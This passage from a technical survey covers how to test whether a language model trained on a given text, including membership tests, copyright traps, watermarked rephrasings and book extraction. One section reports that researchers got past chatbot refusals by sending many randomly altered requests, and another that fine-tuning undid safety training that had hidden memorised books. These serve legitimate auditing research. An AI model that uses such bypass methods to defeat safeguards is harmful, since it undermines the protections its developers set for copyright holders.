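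### How much of the signal returns

To test the method, Li and colleagues took 200 texts that the tested model had not trained on and used a language model to rewrite them. They fine-tuned the tested model on 100 of the rewritten texts and kept the other 100 as non-members.

The first experiment measured how much rewriting the training text weakens the tests. For a Llama-2 model fine-tuned on original Wikipedia articles, the loss score had an AUC of 1.000. For one fine-tuned on lyrical rewrites of the articles and tested on the originals, the AUC was 0.539, and the test caught 4% of members at a 5% false positive rate, slightly fewer than guessing would. The reference ratio's AUC fell from 0.971 to 0.603.

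The table shows the loss score before and after the search, averaged over many rewriting instructions. In the first row, the developer's style was one of the 23 on the list, while in the other rows, Li and colleagues used instructions written to fall outside it.

| Tested model and texts | AUC on originals | AUC after the search | Caught at 5% false positives, originals | Caught at 5% false positives, after the search |
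|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B, Wikipedia, listed styles | 0.637 | 0.766 | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| Pythia 6.9B, Wikipedia | 0.627 | 0.755 | 9.2% | 22.9% |
| Llama-2 7B, Wikipedia | 0.645 | 0.736 | 11.1% | 26.9% |
| Falcon 7B, Wikipedia | 0.644 | 0.712 | 11.5% | 20.2% |
| Pythia 6.9B, web pages | 0.584 | 0.673 | 7.2% | 13.0% |
| Pythia 6.9B, Hacker News | 0.542 | 0.627 | 6.3% | 8.7% |

The search improved detection in every row, but never came close to the perfect detection possible with the original training text. On Hacker News threads, the test still caught hardly more members than guessing. At the stricter 1% false positive rate, the loss score in the first row caught 11.2% of members after the search, compared with 4.7% before. If 5% of the tested texts were members, about 37% of the texts it flagged would be members, compared with 20% before. These figures are rough because there were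 only 100 non-members.

The tester doesn't need to use the same language model as the developer. When GPT-4o had rewritten the training texts, the loss score reached 0.803 with GPT-4o as the helper, 0.834 with Claude and 0.790 with DeepSeek. The search also helped when the developer had reworded only half of the texts. Rewriting by people was harder to undo. On a set of impolite sentences that human annotators had made polite, the loss score rose from 0.687 to 0.751, but the score of another attack, ReCall, fell from 0.649 to 0.566.

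The search found the right style for only 7 of the developer's 23 listed instructions. The average AUC of five attacks rose by about 0.12 in those 7 cases and by about 0.08 in the other 16. For example, when the developer had turned articles into news reports, the search produced a list of frequently asked questions, and the AUC still rose from 0.793 to 0.904. One possible reason is that language models use similar phrasing across styles, so any machine rewriting brings the suspect texts closer to the developer's versions. Because the search usually finds the wrong style, the novelist could not present the instruction she found as a reconstruction of what the developer did.

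Li and colleagues also made detection easier than it would be in practice. They trained with LoRA for 30 passes over 100 texts, which is why the loss score was perfect on the originals. They did not test pretraining, where even a perfect reconstruction of the paraphrase might give the novelist only a faint signal, because the model may have seen the text just once.

### Searching until something separates

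Each new rewriting gives the tester another chance to find a difference that has nothing to do with training. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, illustrates the general problem with a cartoon in which scientists test many colours of jelly bean for a link with acne until one colour passes the usual test of significance. If each of k independent tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

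$$1 - 0.95^k$$

Synthesis Data Reversion tries five styles and up to ten refinements on the full set of texts. If 15 independent attempts each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 54%.

With 100 suspect texts and 100 held-out texts, the AUC of a useless test varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.04, so a single test would exceed 0.57 about 5% of the time. The best of 15 independent attempts would average 0.57 and exceed 0.61 about 5% of the time. The real attempts all rewrite the same texts, so they are not independent, and choosing the best one inflates the AUC by less than this. Li and colleagues describe no separate set of texts for the final measurement, so some of the improvement in their table may come from choosing the best result. Luck of this size could not explain the whole rise from 0.637 to 0.766 on Wikipedia, but it could explain a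 larger share of the 0.085 rise on Hacker News.

To check whether the search itself could create false evidence of training, they ran a negative control. They applied the whole search to a Pythia model that had not trained on the suspect texts or any rewritten version of them, once with arXiv papers and once with Wikipedia articles. After the search, four attacks had AUCs between 0.440 and 0.499, no better than chance (0.5), so the search did not create false evidence.

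This is reassuring but limited. The control covers only two datasets, and a method that raised a false alarm in half of all cases would pass two independent checks a quarter of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is below 5% would take 59 runs in a row without a false alarm. The control also divided similar texts at random, so the search had no real difference to find. The novelist, however, would compare her book with other people's books, and a search that rewards any separation could settle on a style that exaggerates the differences between authors.

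### Held-out texts, fresh data and corrections

Even texts by one author can differ too much for a reliable comparison. Zhao and colleagues shuffled a single blogger's posts and fine-tuned a Pythia model on one part for one pass. They then ran the pooled test of Maini and colleagues on two other parts that the model had not trained on. In all five versions of the experiment, the test wrongly identified one of these two parts as training data, with p-values of 0.002 or less, even though a neural classifier could barely tell them apart (AUCs between 0.52 and 0.59).

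Zhao and colleagues explain that every post has its own subject, so a random split still leaves small differences in vocabulary. The differences grew when they took more excerpts from each post. Another likely cause is that the test counts excerpts from one post as independent evidence. The novelist can avoid this by treating a whole book, or all the books by one author, as one unit.

Zhao and colleagues propose training a model on the suspect texts to write synthetic held-out texts, then correcting for the remaining difference between the two sets. They train one classifier on the text alone and another on the text plus the membership scores, and count only the second classifier's advantage as evidence. But Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, found that this method often failed with only 2,000 texts per group. On parts of the Pile, it gave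 the right answer in 12 of 32 checks, compared with 28 for the method of Maini and colleagues, which had real held-out texts from the same source. On Hacker News threads, it flagged the held-out threads and missed the training threads at all four model sizes. The method of Maini and colleagues gave false positives when the held-out texts came from a different distribution. Across all their experiments, covering three methods and 25 models, 201 of 335 verdicts were correct.

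A tester who searches for the way the developer rewrote the texts therefore needs fresh texts for the final test. She divides the suspect works and the comparison works in two, looks for the best rewriting instruction on one half, and fixes the instruction, the attack and the threshold before she scores the other half. *Valid Post-selection Inference in Assumption-lean Linear Regression*, a 2018 statistics paper, explains that this works for any kind of search, formal or informal, as long as the halves are independent. It also warns that an analyst can try several divisions and report the most favourable one.

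*Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (2024), a paper on auditing companies' algorithms, suggests a way to make this harder. The auditor repeats the whole procedure for many random divisions, takes the median p-value, and rejects the null hypothesis only if the median is below half the usual limit, which is 2.5% for a 5% test. In a dispute, the novelist and the developer could also agree on a random seed before anyone queries the model.

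Holding back half of the texts makes the final test less precise. With 50 works on each side, the AUC of a test with no predictive power has a standard deviation of about 0.058. A true AUC of 0.766 would still be more than four standard deviations above chance, but a true AUC of 0.55 would be indistinguishable from chance. A group of authors with hundreds of books would have enough to divide, but a single novelist would not.

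To get a p-value for the final test, the tester can repeatedly shuffle the labels that mark which works are suspect and recalculate the AUC each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give an AUC at least as high as the real labels do. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026), which describes how to search for kinds of input on which a language model fails, uses 499,999 shuffles and applies each one to every candidate. It then corrects for the number of candidates with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which ranks the p-values and sets a stricter limit when there are more of them. A publisher who tests hundreds of titles needs this kind of correction, and so does a tester who tries several attacks on the fresh texts. Shuffling is valid only if the two groups would have similar scores had the model been trained on neither, so it cannot correct for poorly chosen comparison books.

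It would also be useful to check that a classifier that never queries the tested model cannot separate the rewritten suspect texts from the rewritten comparison texts. The tester should then run the whole search on a model that finished training before the suspect books existed. If the search succeeds on that model too, the result reflects a difference between the books and is not evidence of training.

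### Asking about the content

A model can learn a fact from a sentence without learning to predict the sentence word for word. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) tested this on models they pretrained themselves. They inserted known texts into the training data a known number of times, from zero to 256, so that they could compare what the models remembered with how often each text appeared.

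Some of the inserted texts were short biographies of invented people, each with a name and details such as a nationality, a birthplace, a date of birth, a university, an occupation and an email address. For a separate pair of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, Wei and colleagues replaced the biographies with paraphrases written by another language model, so a biography due to appear 64 times appeared in 64 different wordings. An automatic check confirmed that every paraphrase kept all the details. They pretrained these models on 100 billion tokens, whereas nearly all the other evidence on paraphrase so far does not cover pretraining.

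They then tested whether the models could supply a missing detail, either by choosing from a list of candidates or by writing the answer.

| What the tester provided | Result for the 8-billion-parameter models |
|---|---|
| The whole biography except one detail, with candidates to choose from | 100% correct after exact copies, 89% after paraphrases |
| Only the person's name, at high copy counts | More accurate after paraphrases than after exact copies |

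To explain the second, more surprising result, Wei and colleagues suggest that varied wording gives the model a stronger memory of the meaning, while exact copies teach it a fixed string of words. A question that gives only a name shares little wording with the original biography, so a model that has memorised the string may not recognise the connection. The advantage of paraphrases depended on the size of the model and the form of the question. After the smaller model had trained on paraphrases, they could not get it to write out the missing details at all.

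Wei and colleagues found no such carry-over for exam questions. They inserted paraphrased questions and answers from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and then asked the original questions. Both models scored at the level of random guessing (25%). The researchers suspect that a few examples in pretraining lead a model to memorise them without improving at the task in general. The design may also have contributed. Every paraphrased biography repeated the same names and details exactly, which linked the versions, but a reworded exam question may share much less with the original.

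A novel is more like the biographies in this respect. A paraphrase would probably keep the characters' names and what happens to them, so the model could learn that Marta locked the ferry office without seeing the novelist's sentence. But the strongest results in *Hubble* come from many copies, and a novel's minor details may appear only once in each copy. Wei and colleagues also found that a model remembers a text less well when the same number of copies is spread through a larger training set, and the pretraining sets of commercial models are far larger than 100 billion tokens.

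### Privacy and copying are different questions

If a chatbot's answers reveal someone's home town and date of birth, that person loses privacy whether the developer trained on the original record or on a paraphrase. The biography results show that rewording alone does not remove this risk. SOFT, which rewords sensitive records so that membership tests miss them, could leave the facts in the model. A negative result from a test on the original wording therefore does not show that the model contains no facts about a person.

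Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Have You Ever Seen Them?*, test whether information about a person or organisation was anywhere in a model's training data, using only the model's written answers. They give the model a name and a list of related names, ask who the person is, and repeat the question with changes such as reordering the list. If the model has information about the person, its answers should agree. On OpenLLaMA, the best version of the test reached an AUC of 0.97 for people, but results for organisations were worse.

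Zhu and Yang trained their classifier on four fifths of the names and used the rest for a single final evaluation, which avoids the problem of repeated searching. The non-members are a weaker point. The researchers invented them by joining half of one real name to half of another, and took each one's related names from different Wikipedia pages. A real person's related names all came from one page, so they fit together. The model may answer more consistently about real people because of that fit, even if it has learned little about them.

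Where a model learned a fact matters a great deal for copyright, although copyright does not generally protect facts. A model that can name the detective in a bestselling crime novel may have learned the name from reviews, an encyclopedia article or a fan site. A model can also infer some facts it has never read. The *Hubble* models that had never trained on the biographies could often infer an invented person's nationality from the name alone, because names and nationalities are correlated in ordinary text.

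Obscure books should therefore give better evidence. In *Cloze Encounters*, Jia and Nagaraj (2025) hid a name in short passages from 12,916 books and asked language models to supply it. Models did better on books in Books3, a collection of pirated books, and the difference was larger for less popular books. In *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, Sag objects to the paper's claim that access to Books3 improves the performance of some models by 21 to 23%. He attributes that result to the paper's method and its very narrow definition of performance. Guessing hidden names is a poor measure of a model's general ability, but it is closer to what the novelist wants to know.

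She could ask about details that no review or summary would mention, such as where Marta dropped the key, and ask similar questions about comparable books that the developer cannot have used. She could also test a model released before her book came out, to see how many answers a model can guess. She should write all the questions before she sees any answers, since choosing the ones that worked would repeat the problem of searching. If the model she is testing still did much better on her book, the most likely explanation would be that its training data contained the book, a paraphrase or a very detailed summary, though she could not determine which from the answers alone.

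## Marking a text before publication

An outsider who tests a finished model has to choose non-members (texts the model was not trained on) after training, such as newer books or novels by other authors. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that no such choice gives a known false-positive rate. A novelist can get a known rate if, before publishing, she draws a mark at random, puts it in her text, and keeps the marks she did not draw as non-members.

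### Why the false-positive rate has no known limit

A test's false-positive rate for a particular book is the chance that the test flags the book when the model did not train on it. Measuring this rate would require training the same model many times without the book and counting the flags. Outsiders don't know the training data, and the repeated training would be far too expensive. Testers instead count how many comparison books the test flags on the one model they have.

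The two rates can be very different. Zhang and colleagues imagine a book that the model was not trained on. The model's loss on this book is 0 in half of all training runs and 1 in the other half, while its loss on every comparison book is always 1. A test that flags any loss below 0.5 would wrongly flag the book half the time, but a tester would estimate a false-positive rate of zero from the comparison books. The example is artificial, but a tester with a single model cannot rule out a milder version of it.

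Comparing texts from before and after the training cutoff only partly helps. Some developers, including OpenAI, acknowledge that their data may contain material from after the official cutoff. A developer may also have collected a source long before the cutoff. The source's last texts before the cutoff would then be missing from the training data too, and a test comparing them with later texts would find nothing even if the developer had trained on older ones.

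Unpublished drafts, which Maini and colleagues proposed as non-members, have a less obvious flaw. Suppose J. K. Rowling had chosen her hero's name at random, with "Leo Osborne" as likely as "Harry Potter". A model trained on none of her books would still predict a page about Harry Potter better than the same page about Leo Osborne, because reviews, fan sites and encyclopedias mention only Harry Potter. A model can therefore predict a published text better than an unpublished draft because it trained on other texts that the published one influenced.

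This argument shows that the false-positive rate is unknown, not that it is high. Experiments on models with public training data measure error rates, but only for those models.

### The rank test

Suppose the novelist makes a list of 1,000 random strings, draws one, and publishes it in a hidden part of the web page that carries her text. Later she scores all 1,000 strings under the tested model and ranks them. If she has decided to flag the model whenever her string is among the top k of N, then

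$$\text{false-positive rate} \le \frac{k}{N}$$

Any model that did not train on her string still ranks the 1,000 strings in some order. She drew her string at random, independently of that order, so the chance that it lands in the top k places is k in 1,000. Her string would therefore come first with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and reach the top ten with a probability of 1%. This holds however oddly the model behaves, and she doesn't need to know anything about the training data.

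The guarantee holds only if the author draws the string uniformly at random and her choice does not affect the rest of the training data. A meaningless code that only web crawlers read meets the second condition, but a memorable phrase that reviewers quote does not. She must also be able to prove that she made the draw before publication, for example by leaving the list and the chosen string in a sealed deposit. If she tests ten models, the chance that at least one ranks her string first by luck rises to about 1%.

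The formula limits only false accusations. Whether the string ranks high after real training is a question for experiments.

### Copyright traps

Mapmakers used to add invented streets to their maps so they could recognise copies. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, applied the idea to books. They used a language model to invent passages and inserted each one at random places in a book, up to 1,000 times. Working with the developers of CroissantLLM, a French and English model with 1.3 billion parameters, they put 7,500 marked public-domain books into its 3 trillion tokens of training data. The model was trained on each copy twice. They left other passages, invented in the same way, out of the data to serve as non-members.

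Two earlier membership tests had AUCs of only 0.513 and 0.524 on unmarked books. The table gives the AUC for the traps under a version of the reference ratio that divides one model's loss by the other's.

| Length of the trap in tokens | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.490 | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 | 0.510 | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 | 0.550 | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

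With 500 traps in each group, chance can move an AUC by about 0.04 either way, so only long and heavily repeated traps clearly worked. Less predictable traps also worked better. Among 100-token traps repeated 1,000 times, the AUC was about 0.65 for the most predictable and about 0.8 for the least predictable.

The strongest trap adds 100,000 tokens to a book, about the average length of the books in the experiment. It would make the novelist's 130,000-token book 77% longer. Meeus and colleagues accept that this may not be practical for book authors and recommend traps mainly for online publishers, who can hide them from readers. The researchers put a trap in an invisible part of a web page and confirmed that a standard web crawler collected it. A publisher can spread the copies over many short articles, so the length of each one matters little.

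The traps experiment did not include a rank test, as Zhang and colleagues point out, but its AUCs suggest how well one would work. With an AUC of 0.748, a published trap would rank about 250th on average in a list of 1,000, so one marked book would prove little. A publisher could mark many books, each with its own randomly drawn trap, and average the ranks. By a rough calculation, an 80% chance of detection with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 would take about 20 books with 1,000 copies of a trap in each, or about 65 books with 100 copies in each.

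### STAMP: several rewordings, one published

*STAMP Your Content* (Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi, 2025) avoids the extra text by putting the mark in the choice of words. The owner has a language model write several watermarked rephrasings of each document. For each word, the software uses a secret key and the preceding words to divide the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list, then slightly raises the probability of the green words. Each version uses a different key, and therefore different lists, so the wording changes but the meaning stays the same. The owner publishes one version and keeps the others private.

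To test a model, the owner compares the perplexity of each published version with the average perplexity of its m private versions:

$$d_i = PPL(\text{public}_i) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} PPL(\text{private}_{ij})$$

Training on the published version lowers its perplexity, so a paired t-test checks whether the average of d_i is below zero. The human original would be a poor comparison, because language models tend to assign lower perplexity to machine-written text. Versions with different keys are much more alike, and a word-counting classifier scored only 0.51 to 0.57 at telling them apart.

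Rastogi and colleagues continued the pretraining of a one-billion-parameter Pythia model on 6.7 billion tokens, which included four sets of 1,000 exam and quiz questions rephrased with a watermark. Each set had 35,000 to 61,000 tokens, less than 0.001% of the data, and appeared once. Testing the model for training on the watermarked sets gave p-values between 0.000007 and 0.0007, while ordinary membership tests on single questions had an AUC of about 0.5, which is chance level. Rephrasing without the watermark gave weaker results, with p-values between 0.001 and 0.02. On the original Pythia model, which had not trained on the watermarked questions, the p-values were 0.31 or higher.

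About 600 questions were enough for a p-value near 0.001, and using more than five private versions added almost no benefit. For longer texts, Rastogi and colleagues treated each paragraph as a separate unit. The p-value was 0.0024 for 44 newsletter posts totalling about 95,000 tokens, and about 3 in a trillion for 500 scientific abstracts with a similar amount of text. The newsletter result is the better guide to a novel, because both are long texts by one author. The training run was tiny by commercial standards. The evidence weakened as the corpus grew, though hardly at all between 4 and 6 billion tokens, and nobody has repeated the test with trillions.

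The same versions also allow a rank test. With five private versions of each paragraph, a model that did not train on the text has a 1 in 6 chance of ranking the published version first. Over 600 paragraphs, it would rank the published version first about 100 times, and the chance of it doing so 130 or more times is about 1 in 1,000. This calculation requires the published version of each paragraph to be chosen by a separate random draw. In the newsletter and abstract tests, one key marked all the published versions, so a model that happened to favour that key's words could have favoured them throughout. Rastogi and colleagues checked for this by marking new texts with the same key and found no false alarm, with p-values of 0.07 for abstracts and 0.73 for posts.

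As with any membership test, the novelist should leave out widely quoted passages.

### SPECTRA: a paraphrase chosen by its score

Shetty, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Perturb Your Data*, describe SPECTRA, which needs no watermark. A large language model writes ten paraphrases of each document. A separate scoring model, which has not trained on the text, gives each paraphrase a Min-K%++ score. The owner publishes one paraphrase, drawn so that its score is likely to be close to the original's, and keeps the original private. To test a model M, the owner calculates for each document

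$$r_M = \frac{S_M(\text{published})}{S_M(\text{original})}$$

where S_M is the Min-K%++ score under M. Suppose the scoring model gives the original −1.00 and the published paraphrase −1.02, a ratio of 1.02. The tested model gives them −1.10 and −0.99, a ratio of 0.90. These scores are negative and training moves them towards zero, so a lower ratio under the tested model points to training. A paired t-test compares the two models' ratios over all the documents.

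Shetty and colleagues marked 500 short documents from each of three sources and 216 excerpts from scientific papers, each 100 to 200 words long. They continued pretraining a 410-million-parameter Pythia model with 5 billion tokens of other text. They also ran STAMP on the same sources.

| Source | SPECTRA, model trained on the texts | SPECTRA, model not trained on them | STAMP, model trained on the texts |
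|---|---|---|---|
| Medical papers | 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Wikipedia | 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Hacker News | 3 × 10⁻⁶⁰ | 0.59 | 0.0007 |
| Scientific papers | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 0.003 | 0.15 |

At the researchers' threshold of 0.0001, SPECTRA gave the right answer every time, and 100 to 150 documents were enough. The researchers state that each set of documents made up less than 0.001% of the training data, but their token counts put the shares between 0.001% and 0.003%. STAMP did much worse here than in its developers' experiments, perhaps because the model was smaller and there were fewer texts.

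SPECTRA's p-values do not give the probability of a false accusation. If a model was not trained on the text, a valid test gives a p-value below 0.05 in one of 20 cases. SPECTRA gave one for three of the four sources, and again for three of five other models that were too old to have trained on the scientific papers. The test compares two different models, which may differ in how well they predict machine paraphrases for reasons unrelated to the text. Choosing the paraphrase at random does not fix this. When Shetty and colleagues did that but still compared two models, the p-value for Wikipedia was 0.00002 on a model that had not trained on the texts, a false positive even at their strict threshold. To guarantee the false positive rate, the owner has to compare the published version with the other versions that could have been published, using the same model.

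### What the marks cost the author

STAMP and SPECTRA both replace the author's sentences with a machine's. Rastogi and colleagues asked researchers to judge rephrasings of their own abstracts. The researchers preferred 4 of the 40 rephrasings to the original, accepted 24 as they were, and wanted minor edits to 11 and major edits to one. A paraphrase can also add errors. One SPECTRA paraphrase of a Wikipedia biography called a rugby player "renowned" and credited him with leading a hockey club to success, when the original mentioned only that he was its captain. Another paraphrase turned an online conversation between several people into a summary, which suggests that novels with a lot of dialogue may also be paraphrased badly.

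A novelist is unlikely to accept either method, but the rank test does not require machine-written text. She could write two versions of each of 600 sentences, making sure she likes both equally well, and toss a coin to decide which one to publish. A model that did not train on the book would prefer the published version in about 300 pairs, and the chance of it doing so in 339 or more is less than 1 in 1,000. If training led the model to prefer the published version 58% of the time, the count would reach 339 in about four out of five tests. Nobody has tested this kind of mark, and a single exposure in pretraining may have a smaller effect than that on such short passages.

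### Deduplication and paraphrasing before training

Developers often remove duplicates from their training data. Some use filters that delete repeated runs of 50 or more tokens, which would leave only one copy of a 100-token trap. With one copy, the AUC was only 0.55. Meeus and colleagues expect most traps to survive because developers usually remove only duplicate documents. Shilov and colleagues found that changing a few tokens in each copy can get a trap past the stricter filters with little loss of detection, at least in fine-tuning. STAMP and SPECTRA need only one copy, so deduplication should affect them less. It could still remove the marked version if the developer also had a nearly identical text, such as an earlier edition, but neither team reports testing this.

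No one has tested any of the three methods on a model that trained on a paraphrase of the marked text. Weinberg (2026) claims in *SIGIL* an AUC of 0.864 for hidden marks even after a developer paraphrases everything, but he trained no model. He simulated the scores and assumed that 31% of the marks would survive, so the result depends on his assumptions.

Paraphrasing may be especially damaging to STAMP and SPECTRA, because the published and private versions of a text share the same names and events and differ only in wording. A developer's paraphrase mostly keeps the names and events but replaces the wording. The effect on a trap depends largely on whether the rewriting model copies the invented passage, rewords it or leaves it out.

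Random details of the story might survive paraphrasing better. The novelist could choose each of 20 minor details, such as the number on the ferry office door, at random from ten equally plausible options. Later she would ask the tested model to pick from the same options. A model that had not been trained on the book would get eight or more right only about once in 2,400 trials, even if it favored some options over others. The *Hubble* experiments showed that models can learn such details from paraphrases, but mostly when the training data contained many copies, and nobody has tried the method on a novel.

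### Works already in print

All three methods require the owner to mark the text before the developer collects it. They also require token probabilities, which the developers of closed models may withhold. A new edition of an old novel can carry a mark, but a positive result would then show only that the model trained on the new edition.

Some published texts already contain random strings. Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, use shortened web addresses, cryptocurrency wallet addresses and hashes (codes that software calculates from a file). For each string, they generate 127 others of the same type and rank the real one among them. If the model did not train on the strings, the ranks should be spread evenly. With 100 strings per dataset, the p-value was below 0.01 in all 31 checks on data that Pythia and OLMo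 models had trained on, and above 0.06 in all seven checks on data they had not trained on.

The generated strings must match the format of the real ones exactly, because even a difference in capitalization caused false positives. If another website copied the string, the model could have learned it there. The method suits software documentation and technical forums, but novels rarely contain such strings. For a novel already in print, Zhang and colleagues accept one other kind of proof, getting the model to reproduce a long passage.

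## Looking for the text in the model's output

The most direct way to show that a model trained on a passage is to get the model to reproduce it, which researchers call extraction. The tester prompts the model with the beginning of the passage and compares the continuation with the original. The result is easier to judge than a membership score because anyone can read the two texts side by side. But extraction fails for most books, including many that the model trained on, and it depends heavily on exact wording.

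In the standard version, the tester takes 100 consecutive tokens from the work, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it produces the other 50 (about 38 words) exactly. The model picks the most probable token at each step, so the answer is yes or no. Chatbots usually draw each token at random from the more probable ones instead. A tester who can see token probabilities can calculate how often such a model would write the passage:

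$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_{50}$$

If every token has a probability of 0.9, P is only 0.5%. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) counted a passage as extracted if P was at least 0.1%. That requires a typical token probability of about 87%, or a log-likelihood per token of about −0.14. In the earlier invented example, the novelist's book scored −1.54, which would make P about 10⁻³³.

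### Why chance is a poor explanation for a long match

A model can often predict the next word of a text it was not trained on, but to reproduce a passage it has to get every word right. Even if it gave each correct token a probability of 0.5, it would produce a given 50-token continuation only about once in 10¹⁵ attempts.

Cooper and colleagues tested this on four books published in 2025, after Meta had trained its Llama 3.1 models. They cut one of them, a novel, into about 62,000 overlapping passages. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, the most probable continuation had roughly a 1 in 10¹⁶ chance of being generated, 13 orders of magnitude below their threshold. A poor choice of comparison books can reverse the result of a membership test, but it seems very unlikely to explain a gap this large.

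Short matches are much weaker evidence. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) prompted OLMo 2 32B with 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after its training cutoff. With 10-token continuations, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages and the estimated false positive rate was 1.84%, so ordinary predictability could account for about a quarter of the apparent extractions. With 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the only later passage that matched turned out to be in the training data after all. The later passages may have been harder to predict because their subjects were newer, in which case more than a quarter of the 10-token extractions would be false.

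### Famous passages and leading prompts

A match shows that the passage, or something very close to it, was in the training data, but the model may not have trained on the whole book. Microsoft did not train its Phi 4 model on whole copyrighted books, yet Cooper and colleagues extracted text from four small areas of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. These areas contain widely copied quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and part of a speech by Barack Obama. The seven largest models in the study memorised the same two areas of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, both of which contain famous lines.

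Prompts can also produce misleading results. If the tester pastes in a passage and asks a capable chatbot to repeat it, the chatbot will repeat unseen text as readily as training data. The novelist should therefore search the web for anything she extracts and run the same prompts on a similar book that the model cannot have seen.

### Books in open-weight models

In 2025, Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3. They drew 100 of the books at random and chose the rest, which included bestsellers, obscure titles and works by authors who were suing Meta. They moved a 100-token window through each book, ten characters at a time, and calculated P for the second half of each window. Coverage is the share of a book's characters in at least one extractable continuation.

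Average memorisation rates hid large differences between books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, but coverage was about 96% for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and nearly complete for *1984*. Coverage was below 0.4% for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors suing Meta, even though Meta had trained the model on Books3. Most of the 200 books had less than 2% coverage.

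High coverage alone does not let a reader recover a book, because each 50-token piece needs a prompt taken from the book. But Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B the first few words of *Harry Potter* and then fed its own output back to it, adding only the chapter headings. The model generated the whole novel almost word for word, with a similarity of 0.992 to the original, where 1 is a perfect match.

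### Books in commercial chatbots

Outsiders cannot control a commercial chatbot in this way, and its developer may have trained it to refuse requests for copyrighted text. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four such models in August and September 2025. The researchers gave each model the opening words of a book, asked it to continue, and, if the reply was close enough to the original, kept asking for more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers sent many randomly altered versions of the request until one worked. They counted only near-verbatim blocks of at least 100 words that appeared in the same order as in the book.

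| Model | Share of *Harry Potter* extracted | Longest block in words | Cost of the queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, after bypassing refusals | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1, after bypassing refusals | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

The settings differed between models, so the table can't be used to rank them. *Harry Potter* was an extreme case. Across the 13 books, 11 of them in copyright, most runs extracted 10% or less of the book. As expected, the method failed to extract a novel published in July 2025, after the training cutoffs of all four models. It also failed to extract *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel that is in Books3.

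### Fine-tuning on plot summaries

Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, extracted books without putting any of their text in the prompt. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full excerpts. In the main experiment, they fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's books and tested on books by 32 other authors. The model wrote 100 versions of each test excerpt from a summary. After removing phrases that were already in the summary, they counted a word of the book as covered if it was part of a run of at least five matching words in any version.

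Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o's output covered 7.4% of the average book and never matched more than 26 words in a row. After fine-tuning on other authors' books, average coverage across the three models was 48.5%, and the longest matching runs exceeded 460 words.

The 48.5% figure overstates the copying. Runs of five to nine words made up 76.6% of the covered text, about the length of the 10-token continuations that models often complete without having seen them. Liu and colleagues compared the books with unrelated text and estimated that chance would produce far less overlap than they found, but a short run is still weak evidence about any one passage. Runs of 50 words or more made up only 5.6% of the covered text, or roughly 3% of an average book. Some results were much higher, such as 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* for GPT-4o.

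The fine-tuning data did not contain the test books, so the long runs must come from earlier training. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright and widely available online, worked about as well as fine-tuning on Murakami, while synthetic stories produced almost no long runs. Llama 3.1 405B is available with and without the training that turns a model into a chatbot. Coverage reached 92% without that training, fell to 10–25% with it, and rose to 50–80% after fine-tuning on Murakami. Chatbot training had therefore mostly hidden the memorised text without removing it.

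Liu and colleagues also asked whether the developers had trained on complete books. All but one of the 81 test books were in Books3 or Library Genesis, another pirate collection. They then searched two sets of web pages, totalling more than 8 trillion tokens, for the longest runs from each book. About 90% of the runs longer than 150 words had no exact match. When the search ignored capital letters and punctuation, that fell to about 13%. Web copies could explain most of the long runs, which weakens the case that the models must have trained on complete books.

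### Adding up partial matches

A tester who can see only a model's text output can also use partial matches as a membership score. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) does this with the N-Gram Coverage Attack. An n-gram is a run of n words or tokens. The attack gives the model the first half of a text and collects 50 to 100 continuations. For each continuation, it calculates the share of the real second half that lies within matching runs of at least a set length. It then combines these shares into one score, for example by taking the highest.

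The attack reached AUCs of 0.84 to 0.91 against three GPT-3.5 models on the book excerpts in BookMIA, but a blind classifier did about as well on that dataset. Hallinan and colleagues conclude that newer OpenAI models are more robust to membership tests, but their results on two sets of Wikipedia articles conflict.

| Model | AUC, old articles against new articles | AUC, old and new versions of the same articles |
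|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (January 2024 version) | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.73 | 0.55 |

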